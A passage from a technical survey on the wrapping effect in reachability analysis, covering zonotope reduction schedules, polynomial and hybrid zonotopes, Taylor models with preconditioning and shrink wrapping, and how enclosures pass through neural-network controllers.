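This surplus widens the range of the cart's next position, ¾p + ½v. The position's largest deviation from the centre is 4.05 for the original zonotope, 4.20 for the reduced one and 6.20 for a full box. The reduction therefore causes about 7% of the error that a full box would cause at this step.

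The new generators start out parallel to the axes, but the loop's matrix then turns them. If a later reduction boxes them again, the error compounds as it does with plain boxes. The growth rate depends on how often the program boxes the large generators. For example, if the matrix turns the set by 45 degrees per step, boxing everything at every third step instead of every step lowers the growth factor per step from 1.41 to about 1.12.

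### Kühn's schedule

Kühn devised a schedule that avoids exponential growth. It stores the generators in m blocks, each with as many generators as there are dimensions. Every step adds a block for the latest disturbance or error, so the program must merge some blocks into a box to keep the number at m.

Kühn observes that boxing the smaller of two blocks at each step still lets the error grow exponentially, because the blocks take turns being smaller and each gets boxed every second step on average.

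Kühn's *cascade reduction* gives the two blocks fixed roles. The program merges each new error into the small block until that block would become larger than the large one. Then it merges everything into the large block, empties the small one and starts again. If each step adds an error of size 1 and the loop does not change sizes, the pair of small and large blocks develops as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
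|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small block | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Large block | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The program encloses the large block in a box at steps 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, only eight times in the first thousand steps.

When the loop also rotates the set, boxing the small block at every step can make that block grow exponentially. The number of steps it needs to reach the large block's size is then proportional to the logarithm of that size. Each full merger multiplies the large block's size by at most a constant, so this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of mergers so far, and the waits between mergers grow like 1, 2, 3, 4. After r mergers, about r²/2 steps have passed. The number of mergers in n steps is therefore proportional to √n, and the error grows like exp(c√n) instead of exp(cn).

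With m blocks the same argument repeats at each level. Kühn proved that the distance between the reduced zonotope and the unreduced one is at most

$$\delta\, c_1 \exp\!\left(c_2\, n^{1/m}\right),$$

where δ bounds the error added per step and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. The proof assumes that products of the loop's matrices stay bounded, which means that the true system does not amplify errors indefinitely. For n = 1,000, the power n^{1/m} is 1,000 for one block, 32 for two, 10 for three and 2 for ten. The constants also change with m, so these figures indicate only the trend.

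Kühn tested the method on a cycle of six maps that shear and stretch the plane and together return every point to where it started. Lohner's QR boxes double in size with each cycle, so after 1,000 steps they are too large by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. With ten blocks, or 20 generators, the cascade produced no visible overestimate in the same number of steps. Kühn found that 3 to 15 blocks are typical, and that adding more beyond some number brings little improvement.

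The theorem covers only exact arithmetic, and Kühn did not know whether it also holds with rounding. It also takes the error added per step as given. In a nonlinear loop this error depends on the size of the enclosure, so δ may grow.

### Comparing reduction methods

A reduction can also use a rotated or slanted box, as in the previous section. The question is then which coordinates to choose.

Kopetzki and colleagues compared several reduction methods on random zonotopes, reducing each zonotope to the smallest possible number of generators, one per dimension. In n dimensions, they took the nth root of the ratio of the new volume to the old, which gives a factor per dimension. The results below are averages for zonotopes with 36 generators in six dimensions.

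| Method | Factor per dimension | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Box parallel to the axes | 1.67 | under 0.001 |
| Box along the principal directions | 1.59 | 0.001 |
| Directions from clustering the generators | 2.47 | 0.18 |
| Best choice among the 14 longest generators | 1.49 | 0.87 |
| Best choice among all generators | 1.45 | 556 |
| Direct minimisation of the volume | 1.39 | 3.4 |

The *principal directions* are perpendicular axes along which the generators vary most. They take almost no time to compute and gave a better average than the plain box in every setting. Direct minimisation gave the tightest result here but took thousands of times as long. Clustering usually did well in three dimensions but occasionally failed, and in one six-dimensional case its factor was 21.8.

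In 20 or more dimensions, only the plain box and the principal directions were fast enough. Kopetzki and colleagues call the advantage of the principal directions slight. In 45 dimensions with 450 generators, it was 7.5% per dimension, which reduces the volume to about a thirtieth of the plain box's. But the 7.5% matters more for a barrier in a single direction.

*Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reached a different conclusion using zonotopes from a simulated pendulum that can hit a wall. It compared seven methods and found that the volume error depended more on the geometry of the sets than on the method. It conjectures that all seven perform about equally well by this measure. The difference could be partly because random generators point in all directions, while a loop tends to turn its generators towards the directions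 it stretches most.

Both comparisons measure volume after reducing a given zonotope. Neither tests how the error compounds when a tool applies the same method at every step, which matters more for a neural feedback loop. Kühn's result suggests that deciding when to box the large generators may matter more than choosing the coordinates.

### Keeping the boxed part out of the loop

For linear loops with a fixed matrix, a program can avoid wrapping by changing the order of the calculation. Le Guernic and colleagues note that most earlier work looked for better shapes to enclose the set at each step. Their algorithm instead never multiplies an enclosed set by a matrix.

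It relies on the fact that the state after k steps is a sum of separate contributions:

$$x(k) = A^k x(0) + z(k-1) + A\,z(k-2) + \dots + A^{k-1} z(0).$$

Here z(j) is the disturbance at step j. The program keeps three sets. X contains the contribution of the initial state, V contains the possible contributions of a single disturbance of a given age, and S collects the disturbances so far. X starts as the initial set, V as the set of possible disturbances and S as the point zero. One step consists of

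$$S \leftarrow S \oplus \mathrm{box}(V), \qquad X \leftarrow AX, \qquad V \leftarrow AV,$$

where ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. The enclosure of the reachable set is X ⊕ S.

The matrix multiplies only X and V, which are exact zonotopes with a constant number of generators. The program encloses a copy of V in a box and adds the box to S. The corners of S may contain unreachable states, but these cannot produce more because the matrix is never applied to S. The range of each coordinate is still exact, because the interval hull of a sum is the sum of the interval hulls.

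For the cart with gusts of up to 0.1, the position bounds are:

| Step | From the initial square | From the gusts | Total | Plain boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

The total converges to 0.11, while the plain boxes keep growing. X always has two generators, V has one, and S is a box, so the thousandth step takes no more computation than the first.

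A neural controller removes both properties that this method needs. The first is the fixed matrix. A single set V can serve for all disturbances only because a disturbance that is j steps old has been multiplied by Aʲ, no matter when it occurred. If the network's linear approximation differs from step to step, each disturbance is multiplied by a different product of matrices. The program then has to track each disturbance separately, which brings back the growing list of generators.

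The second assumption is that the disturbances do not depend on the enclosure. In a neural feedback loop they do, because the tool uses the range of each neuron's input to choose λ and μ, and it obtains this range from the current enclosure. For the cart's neuron, a range of -0.3 to 0.9 gives a slope λ of 0.75 and an error μ of 0.11. If surplus states widen the range by half, to between -0.6 and 1.2, the slope falls to 0.67 and the error rises to 0.20. The surplus in S therefore affects the next step even though no matrix multiplies it, so Kühn's bound does not apply directly to neural feedback loops.

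### Polynomial zonotopes

A *polynomial zonotope* allows products and powers of the factors, so it can represent curved sets that an ordinary zonotope can only enclose. For example, a polynomial zonotope with generator (1, 0) for the factor a and generator (0, 1) for a² exactly represents the curve of points (a, a²) with a between -1 and 1. The curve has no area, but its interval hull, which is an ordinary zonotope, has an area of 2.

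Linear maps still act on the generators alone, so they remain exact. The program can also handle polynomial plants exactly if it keeps all the new products. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced a form that stores only the products that occur. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, implements this form, and the neural network method of Kochdumper and colleagues builds on it.

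For a ReLU whose input z ranges from -1 to 1, the best straight line leaves an error of 1/4 on either side. A parabola does four times better:

$$\max(0,z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 + \tfrac{1}{16} \pm \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

However, the products accumulate quickly. Suppose the initial set in the plane has the factors a and b. A first layer of 20 undecided neurons, each approximated by a parabola, produces the terms a, b, a², ab and b², along with 20 error terms. A second such layer squares combinations of these 25 terms. Merging equal products still leaves more than 340 terms, all within a single control step.

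Polynomial zonotopes therefore need order reduction even sooner than ordinary ones. As *Ellipsotopes* notes, a program can similarly enclose some generators in a box or an ordinary zonotope. This replaces a product such as a² with an independent factor, so the enclosure loses both the curve and the term's relation to a. Wrapping returns, but the remaining terms can still follow the overall bend of the set. Polynomial zonotopes store much the same information as Taylor models, and some tools convert between the two.

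### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes avoid the approximation because their binary factors let them represent every flat-sided piece of the image under a ReLU network.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies zonotopes to recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory from one step to the next. One recurrent network acts as the controller and another models the plant. The method stores each later state together with the initial state that led to it, which preserves the relation between the two at every step.

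To represent a ReLU, the program needs an interval [α, β] that contains the neuron's input. Finding the exact range means solving two *mixed-integer* programs per neuron (optimisation problems in which some variables must be integers), which quickly becomes too slow. Zhang and Xu instead use the faster but looser bounds from CROWN and show that the result is still exact.

The program first builds the graph of the ReLU over the interval [α, β], which consists of two line segments meeting at zero. It then intersects this graph with the set of inputs that can occur. An interval that is too wide makes the segments longer, but the intersection removes the extra length.

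Suppose the true input range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the computed bounds are -0.1 and 1.1. The neuron is always active, but the bounds leave it undecided. An ordinary zonotope would use the band with a half-width of 0.046 and pass this error on to every later step. A hybrid zonotope adds no error, but it gains the extra factors and equations of an undecided neuron, which a neuron known to be active would not need. Loose neuron bounds therefore make a hybrid zonotope larger but not less accurate.

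The number of binary factors eventually becomes the limit, because checking the enclosure against an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program at each step, and the difficulty of that program can grow exponentially with the number of binary factors. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap that number. Their method gives each undecided neuron the score -αβ/2, the area of the triangle around its two segments. It keeps the neurons with the highest scores exact and replaces the graphs of the others with their triangles. Raising the cap never makes the enclosure larger. Once there are triangles, though, loose bounds do affect accuracy, because they make the triangles larger.

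The main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. The plant network has 4 memory units and the controller has 8. The computation had encountered three undecided neurons by step two and nine by step five, so the exact set at step five needed nine binary factors, which allow at most 512 combinations. Capping the binary factors at two kept the enclosures valid but made them visibly larger. The example confirms that the method works, but it doesn't test how far the method scales, because the networks are very small and the run is short. The proof covers the network that models the plant, not the carts.

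For the earlier network with two layers of 20 neurons, 50 control steps could require 2,000 binary factors, 8,000 continuous factors and 6,000 equations. An ordinary zonotope would have 2,000 generators, and a program could reduce that number at any time by replacing some of them with an enclosing box. Another way to limit the size is to simplify the network first. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) replaces a network with one that has fewer neurons and adds a bound on the difference between their outputs, which gives up exactness before the analysis starts.

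## How do Taylor models reduce wrapping, and what stays in the remainder?

Taylor models reduce wrapping by storing each coordinate of the state as a polynomial in the initial state. A polynomial can represent a rotated or bent set, so the program does not have to enclose most of the set in a simpler shape. Whatever the polynomial leaves out goes into an interval called the remainder. Together the remainders form a box, and without further measures this box causes wrapping like any other.

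### A polynomial plus an interval

A Taylor model of degree d for a function f on a box D consists of a polynomial P of degree at most d and an interval I such that f(x) lies in P(x) + I for every x in D. Neumaier traces the idea to work by Lanford around 1980. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their group popularized it from 1996 on with COSY INFINITY, a program they had designed for beam physics.

Makino and Berz, in *Rigorous Higher Order Methods, The Demon of Darkness and Chaos*, state the arithmetic compactly. Write B(P) for an interval that contains all values of P on D. Then

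$$(P_1, I_1) + (P_2, I_2) = (P_1 + P_2,\; I_1 + I_2),$$
$$(P_1, I_1)\cdot(P_2, I_2) = (P_{12},\; B(P_e) + B(P_1)I_2 + B(P_2)I_1 + I_1 I_2).$$

P₁₂ is the part of the product P₁P₂ up to degree d, and P_e is the part above it.

Neher and colleagues multiply models of degree 2 for two familiar functions, with x between -ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.69:

$$e^x \in 1 + x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + [-0.112,\, 0.112], \qquad \cos x \in 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + [0,\, 0.010].$$

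The product of the polynomials is 1 + x - x³/2 - x⁴/4, because the two x² terms cancel. The new polynomial part is therefore 1 + x, and the remainder collects four contributions:

| Source | Interval |
|---|---|
| Truncated terms -x³/2 - x⁴/4 | [-0.225, 0.167] |
| First polynomial times second remainder | [0, 0.020] |
| Second polynomial times first remainder | [-0.112, 0.112] |
| Product of the remainders | [-0.002, 0.002] |
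| Total | [-0.339, 0.301] |

(Neher and colleagues print a total of [-0.295, 0.485] because two of the products contain errors.) More than half of the width comes from truncation.

When one function is put inside another, the outer function's model must be valid for every value that the inner one can take. The model for eˣ above is valid only for arguments up to 0.69, but cos x reaches 1. Neher and colleagues show that inserting the cosine into this model gives an interval of [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0, which does not contain the true value, e ≈ 2.718. A program that handles a neuron's activation function in this way must therefore bound the neuron's input first.

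### Why the polynomial does not wrap

For a linear loop such as the cart with the two-neuron network, the polynomial has degree 1 and stores the same information about the initial state as affine arithmetic. The terms that don't cancel with boxes therefore cancel, as they do in affine arithmetic, and the bounds are exact.

Higher degrees matter when the loop is nonlinear. Neher and colleagues use the system

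$$u' = v, \qquad v' = u^2,$$

with u = 1 + a and v = -1 + b at the start, where a and b lie between -0.05 and 0.05. After 0.1 units of time, a calculation of degree 3 gives

$$u \approx 0.905 + 1.01a + 0.10b, \qquad v \approx -0.909 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a^2,$$

with remainders below 0.0002. The a² term bends the edges of the set. Over longer times the bending becomes severe, and every convex enclosure then has to include the hollow side of the curve.

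Neher and colleagues integrated this system with COSY INFINITY and with AWA, Lohner's solver, which uses rotated boxes, both with series of order 18. The enclosures were similar at first, but AWA's began to grow rapidly shortly before t = 2.8, and it could not continue past t = 3.75. COSY INFINITY reached t = 6. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to COSY INFINITY's non-convex enclosures.

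### The remainder is still a box

A linear map A sends a Taylor model P(x) + I, where I is the remainder box, to AP(x) + AI. AP(x) is still a polynomial, so nothing is lost there. The program replaces the transformed box AI with its interval hull, which multiplies the remainder widths by |A| at every step. Neher and colleagues conclude that the plain Taylor model method has the same divergence problem as plain boxes.

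The loop from the section on growth rates shows how this can spoil a good enclosure:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose both coordinates start between -1 and 1, and the remainder starts with an error of up to 10⁻⁶ in each coordinate, with no errors added later. The table gives the largest contribution of each part to the first coordinate. The last column shows the results with preconditioning, the first of the two remedies below.

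| Step | Polynomial | Plain remainder | Preconditioned remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.00003 | 0.0000009 |
| 24 | 0.032 | 0.00075 | 0.0000003 |
| 36 | 0.0056 | 0.019 | 0.00000007 |

The plain remainder starts a million times smaller than the polynomial part, but by step 36 it is more than three times as large as the polynomial part. In a real computation it would exceed the polynomial part sooner, because truncation, rounding and the approximation of the network add new errors at every step.

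### Preconditioning

Berz and Makino's first remedy is to write the enclosure as two Taylor models, one inside the other. The outer or *left* model converts rotated coordinates y into the state. The inner or *right* model expresses y in terms of the initial state. One step then runs as follows:

1. Advance only the left model, treating y as an unknown in a box.
2. Factorise the linear part of the result as QR, as in Lohner's method.
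3. Keep the centre and Q in the left model. Multiply everything else by the transpose of Q and move it into the right model.
4. Rescale the coordinates so that the right model's range fits between -1 and 1, ready for the next step.

The first step is valid because the right model only supplies values for y, and a calculation that holds for every y in the box also holds for those values.

For the system u' = v, v' = u², with a and b rescaled to run from -1 to 1, Neher and colleagues factorise the linear part after the first step:

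$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.0505 & 0.0050 \\ 0.0095 & 0.0505 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.983 & -0.185 \\ 0.185 & 0.983 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.0514 & 0.0143 \\ 0 & 0.0487 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left model keeps the first factor, a turn of about 11 degrees. The right model receives the second factor, the a² term and the remainder.

In a linear loop the remainder now grows exactly as the box does in Lohner's QR method, with a triangular matrix in place of A. This is why the remainder in the last column of the table shrinks almost as fast as the polynomial part. But the change of coordinates initially makes the remainder wider. After two steps of the nonlinear example, the remainder for u is 2.7 times as wide as without preconditioning, and the benefit appears only after several more steps.

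Other left models are possible. Bünger (2021), in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases*, lists three families that Makino and Berz proposed: parallelepiped, QR and curvilinear preconditioning. Neher and colleagues describe the best choice of left model as an open question.

### Shrink wrapping

The second remedy enlarges the polynomial part until it also covers the remainder, so later steps start from a polynomial with no remainder.

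Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, shows with a one-line example why a larger set can lead to a tighter result. Take the Taylor model x + [-δ, δ] for x between -1 and 1 and multiply it by itself. The rule for products gives

$$x^2 + \delta(2+\delta)\,[-1, 1].$$

With δ = 0.1, this ranges from -0.21 to 1.21. Shrink wrapping replaces the model with 1.1x before squaring, which covers the same interval from -1.1 to 1.1. The square is then 1.21x², which ranges from 0 to 1.21 and so excludes the negative values that a square cannot take.

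The gain in this example comes from avoiding dependency loss. Even if the two remainders were unrelated, the product could not fall below -0.01. The rest of the negative range arises because the program bounds x² separately from x times the remainder, although both contain the same x. Bünger notes that the evidence for shrink wrapping is otherwise numerical, and that no published error analysis fully explains its success.

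In a linear loop, shrink wrapping amounts to the parallelepiped method, in which the edges of the enclosure follow the columns of Aᵏ, so it has the same weakness. Suppose a loop leaves one coordinate unchanged and halves the other. After 20 steps, a square with half-widths of 1 has a half-width of about 10⁻⁶ in the second direction. Absorbing a remainder of 10⁻⁶ there requires stretching the set by a factor of about 2. The original shrink wrapping method multiplies the whole polynomial by this factor, so the set also doubles in the first direction, where the error was negligible.

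Bünger uses a separate factor for each coordinate, which would solve this case but does not help when the columns of the linear part become nearly parallel.

Neumaier also points out that after shrink wrapping, the polynomial's variables no longer stand for the initial state. The enclosure is still valid, but it no longer shows which initial states lead to which final ones.

### An error in the original theorem

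Makino and Berz published a theorem that gives a sufficient enlargement factor. They first change coordinates so that the polynomial is close to the identity, x + S(x), on the box B of all points with coordinates between -1 and 1. Let the remainder be at most d in each of the v coordinates, let s bound the size of S, and let t bound its partial derivatives. The theorem states that multiplying the polynomial by

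$$q = 1 + \frac{d}{(1-(v-1)t)(1-s)}$$

makes its range cover the original range plus the remainder. Bünger found that this is false.

In Bünger's first counterexample, the polynomial part is

$$M(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; x_2 + 0.24x_1^2 - 0.99),$$

and d is 0.0052. The formula gives q = 2. The corner (1, 1) maps to (1, 0.25), so 2M would have to reach this point as well. Its first coordinate requires x₁ = 0.5, and the second then requires x₂ = 1.055, which lies outside the box. The enlarged set thus misses a point of the original one, even before anyone adds the remainder.

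The proof had assumed that multiplying by a factor above 1 moves the whole boundary outwards along each axis. This is true of a box around zero but not of every curved set. The theorem can fail even when S is small and has no constant or linear terms. In Bünger's second counterexample, S = (0, α(x₁² - x₂²)), and the theorem fails for every α between 0 and 1/4. For α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, covering the point (0.995, 1.005) would require x₂ = 1.0005. This leaves a tiny gap in the enclosure, so the method can't guarantee that it encloses every state.

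The corrected version stretches the domain of the polynomial instead of its values, replacing p(x) with p(qx). In its simplest form, let f(x) = x + g(x) in n dimensions and let the remainder be at most r in each coordinate. If t bounds the partial derivatives of g on the enlarged box qB, and nt is below 1, then

$$q = 1 + \frac{r}{1 - nt} \quad\text{gives}\quad f(B) + rB \subseteq f(qB).$$

To prove this, take any point x in B and any error v in the remainder. We need some x' in qB with f(x') = f(x) + v, which is the same as

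$$x' = f(x) + v - g(x').$$

The right-hand side maps the box of half-width q - 1 around x into itself, because nt(q - 1) + r = q - 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution in that box.

A program has to find q by iteration because the derivative bound must hold on a box whose size depends on q. Bünger's algorithm estimates a separate factor for each coordinate, enlarges the estimates slightly, and then verifies the condition. If a factor exceeds 1.01, it switches to a fallback such as enclosing the whole set in a parallelepiped.

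The flaw affects past results because the solver RIOT always used the original shrink wrapping, and Bünger warns that its results may not be verified. COSY INFINITY also implemented the original version. The counterexamples do not show that any published enclosure missed a true solution, but the theorem no longer guarantees that those enclosures contain the true solutions.

### Did Taylor models eliminate wrapping?

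Berz had written that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". Neumaier called this claim unfounded in 2002 because it rested on no theory and very few examples. His critique included the proof given earlier that errors grow at least at the rate ρ(|A|). This proof applies to the remainder of a Taylor model when no additional measures are taken.

Neumaier did not dismiss Taylor models, though. The critique divides wrapping into a part that comes from curvature, which Taylor models can reduce drastically, and a part in the error term, which they leave untouched. It also credits them with handling cancellation well. The expression

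$$\frac{1}{1+x} + \frac{1}{1-x} - \frac{2}{1-x^2}$$

is zero for every x. For x between -0.1 and 0.1, plain interval arithmetic gives about [-0.20, 0.02], and a centred form gives ±0.04. A Taylor model of degree 3 gives about ±0.0002, because the low powers of x cancel exactly.

The strongest evidence for Berz's side came from computing an asteroid's orbit. After Makino tuned both programs, COSY's overestimate per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as long to run. AWA completed only about three revolutions. Neumaier attributed COSY's success to curved enclosures together with shrink wrapping, but suspected that the problem suited the method. Shrink wrapping should work when all directions stretch or shrink at similar rates and fail when the rates differ.

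Neher and colleagues tested this prediction in 2005 on three linear systems with three variables. All initial values had an uncertainty of ±0.001, and the goal was to integrate to t = 100. In the table, "tight" means the final enclosure had almost no visible overestimation, and the large numbers are half-widths.

| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | tight | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
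| Parallelepipeds | stopped at 52.6 | tight | stopped at 75.2 |
| Lohner's QR method | tight | tight | tight |
| Plain Taylor models | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10³⁶ | 9 × 10⁴³ |
| Taylor models with shrink wrapping | 2 × 10¹¹¹ | tight | 2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor models with QR preconditioning | tight | tight | tight |

The results support Neumaier on both points. Plain Taylor models failed on every system, and shrink wrapping worked only for the rotation, where all directions behave alike. QR preconditioning worked on every system, but so did Lohner's older and simpler method. For the rotation, Lohner's method needed 449 steps and the preconditioned Taylor models needed 3,546, a difference that Neher and colleagues attribute partly to their own choice of settings.

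Plain Taylor models failed on the contraction, even though plain boxes handle it. The likely cause is how the solver verifies a remainder. For x' = Bx and a step h, it accepts a new remainder I' if I' contains I + hBI', where I is the old one. Adding these intervals adds their widths, so even the damping terms on the diagonal of B count as growth. The remainder then grows at the rate ρ(|B|), which is 0.82, 1.14 and 1.31 for the three systems. Starting from an error of 10⁻¹³, it would reach 3 × 10²², 5 × 10³⁶ and 5 × 10⁴³ by t = 100, close to the values in the table. Some of the growth in a Taylor model's remainder can therefore come from the verification step rather than from wrapping.

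The closest thing to a reply is *Performance of Taylor Model Methods for Validated Integration of ODEs* (Berz and Makino, 2006). It reports that for linear problems, the long-term error behaves much like that of ordinary integrators without guarantees. For nonlinear problems, it attributes the advantage of Taylor models to keeping the dependence on the initial state to high order, which lets a program follow large initial boxes for longer. Both results are consistent with Neumaier's proof, which concerns Taylor models without remedies such as preconditioning. The original claim was too broad, but preconditioned Taylor models control the linear part of the problem about as well as Lohner's method does, and the nonlinear part much better.

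Bünger's later tests on an asteroid orbit support the same conclusion. After 5.5 years of simulated motion, the first coordinate of the position had an uncertainty of 0.00089 with AWA and 0.00015 with COSY's preconditioned version. Bünger's own solver, which had the corrected shrink wrapping but no preconditioning, gave 0.00012, the smallest of the three, but it reached only about 7.6 years, hardly longer than AWA's 7.4. COSY could not complete 5.5 years with shrink wrapping alone, whereas its preconditioned version reached 23 years without problems.

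### Blunting and extra error variables

Blunting, the compromise between Lohner's axes and the parallelepiped method, is another of these remedies. Jackson, Nedialkov and Neher first studied it as a method for ordinary boxes in *Analysis of the blunting anti‐wrapping strategy* (2007), and Nedialkov and colleagues later analyzed it in full.

To choose new axes, the program scales the edges of the transformed box to length 1, adds to each one ε times the corresponding perpendicular axis from the QR factorisation, and scales them again. A very small ε leaves the slanted edges almost unchanged, and a large one reproduces the QR axes. For matrices whose eigenvalues all have different magnitudes, Nedialkov and colleagues prove that blunting and the QR method have the same long-run growth rate. The relevant matrix entries differ between the two methods by factors of at most 1 + 1/ε, which is 2 for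 ε = 1 but 1,001 for ε = 0.001, the value Berz and Makino suggested.

A small ε also allows the axes to become nearly parallel. In m dimensions, the bound on the norm of the inverse matrix is (1 + 1/ε)(2 + 1/ε)^{m-1}. For m = 2, this bound is 6 when ε = 1 and about a million when ε = 0.001. The analysis does not cover pairs of complex eigenvalues or matrices that change over time, so it offers little guidance for a neural feedback loop that oscillates or whose neurons switch.

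Makino and Berz later tried a different approach, *error parametrization*, which gives the remainder its own variables in the polynomial, one for each state coordinate, and keeps the polynomial linear in them. When a step produces a new remainder, the program adds it to the part that depends on these variables and encloses the sum in a single parallelepiped. The errors keep a direction from one step to the next, as in Kühn's zonotopes, which Neumaier had considered the most promising technique for controlling wrapping.

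### What the polynomial costs

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

coefficients. Each state coordinate needs its own polynomial, and so does each neuron while the program works through the network.

| Variables | Degree 3 | Degree 5 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 66 |
| 4 | 35 | 126 | 1,001 |
| 6 | 84 | 462 | 8,008 |
| 12 | 455 | 6,188 | 646,646 |

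Adding variables for errors increases the number of coefficients. Makino and Berz calculate that a polynomial of degree 33 has 595 coefficients in two variables and 66,045 in four. Keeping the polynomial linear in the two added variables reduces the number to 901.

The computing times reflect these numbers. In Bünger's asteroid test, AWA took about 5 seconds to cover the 5.5 years, preconditioned COSY took almost an hour, and Bünger's solver, on a different computer, took about two hours. INTLAB's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox* recommends trying a solver like AWA first when the initial state is known exactly, because there is then no initial set to bend.

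The degree also has to stay limited because composition raises it quickly. Suppose a program approximates each activation function in a two-layer network by a cubic polynomial. The control is then a polynomial of degree 9 in the state. If the plant is linear, the state after one control step is a polynomial of degree 9 in the initial state. The degree rises to 81 after two steps and 729 after three.

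The program therefore truncates the polynomial. It bounds the range of the terms above the degree limit and adds that bound to the remainder, because discarding the terms could make the enclosure miss reachable states. In the example from INTLAB, the degree limit is 7 and a product contains the term -3x₁⁴x₂⁶, with both variables between -1 and 1. The program replaces this term by the interval [-3, 0]. If a later calculation adds 3x₁⁴x₂⁶, the two terms should cancel, but the program replaces the second by [0, 3] and is left with [-3, 3]. Once in the remainder, the truncated terms no longer depend on the initial state, and they wrap with the rest of it.

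Smaller initial sets help more here than they do with plain boxes. Halving the width of the initial set divides a truncated term of degree d + 1 by 2^{d+1}, which is 16 for a model of degree 3, whereas it halves the wrapping surplus of a plain box. But splitting the initial set can require many pieces. Makino and Berz applied Taylor models of degree 21 or 33 to the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos that repeatedly stretches and folds the plane. For one initial box, 3 pieces were enough for five steps, but seven steps needed 1,386.

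Raising the degree of a Taylor model reduces the truncated terms only if the coefficients stay small enough. Neumaier gives the example of 1/(1 + x + 100x²) for x between -0.1 and 0.1, where the enclosures get worse as the degree increases because the Taylor series diverges at the ends of the interval. The same constraint applies to the choice of degree in tools that carry Taylor models through a neural network, such as Verisig 2.0 and POLAR.

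## Where does wrapping persist at and inside the neural controller?

Preconditioned Taylor models and zonotopes can carry a set through the plant with little wrapping. But the set also has to pass through the network once per control step, and most tools simplify it several times along the way. A typical control step runs as follows:

1. Convert the set of states into the form that the network analyser uses.
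2. Multiply by a layer's weight matrix. Put any part of the set that the tool stores as intervals into a new box.
3. Compute an interval for each neuron's input, and choose bounds on the activation function that hold over this interval.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for the remaining layers.
5. Convert the set of outputs into the form that the plant analyser uses, and follow the plant until the next control step.

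The conversions can lose the relation between state and control, and the boxes inside the network cause wrapping from layer to layer. The intervals for the neurons' inputs do not replace the set, but wider intervals loosen the bounds on the activation functions, so wrapping can still add relaxation error.

### The hand-over between plant and network

The simplest way to connect a network analyser to a plant analyser is to pass only intervals between them. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this design with two strong tools. α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier that builds on CROWN, computed the range of the controls, and Flow\* computed how the plant could evolve under every control in that range. The combination settled only 2 of the 29 tasks in the main comparison, both by showing that the loop misses its target. Dutta and colleagues had seen the same design fail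 in 2019 with a different network analyser. Tight bounds on the network's output help little if the plant analyser has no information about which control belongs to which state.

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, try to reduce the loss at this point. Their tool follows the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. In general neither form converts exactly into the other, so they use a special case, the *structured zonotope*. It has two generators per dimension, arranged in a matrix [M D], where M is square and D is diagonal. The columns of M describe a slanted box, and those of D a box parallel to the axes. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial and a remainder has exactly the same two parts.

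To convert a Taylor model, the program puts the linear coefficients into M. It bounds everything else by intervals, which go into D. Schilling and colleagues give an example with two variables, a and b, between -1 and 1:

$$p_1 = 1.7 - 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a^2, \qquad p_2 = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b^2.$$

The term 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, so the program replaces it by 0.3 ± 0.3, and does the same with 0.6b². The structured zonotope has centre (2.0, 1.5) and generators

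$$(-0.5,\,0.3), \quad (0.4,\,0.8), \quad (0.3,\,0), \quad (0,\,0.3).$$

The zonotope's area is 4.84, compared with 6.72 for its interval hull, so the conversion keeps much of the slant. It loses the bend and the dependence of a² on a. For example, the first coordinate is never below 1.20 in the original set but goes down to 0.8 in the zonotope.

Converting back is exact. The first coordinate becomes 2.0 - 0.5a + 0.4b with a remainder of ±0.3, and the second is converted the same way.

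The choice of which sets to convert matters more. In each control step, the program makes a zonotope copy of the state's Taylor model and sends the copy through the network. It then reduces the resulting zonotope to two generators per control input, converts it into a Taylor model for the controls, and joins this to the original Taylor model of the state. The program never converts that original model, which preserves the relations between position and velocity. Overapproximation in the copy affects the plant only through the controls.

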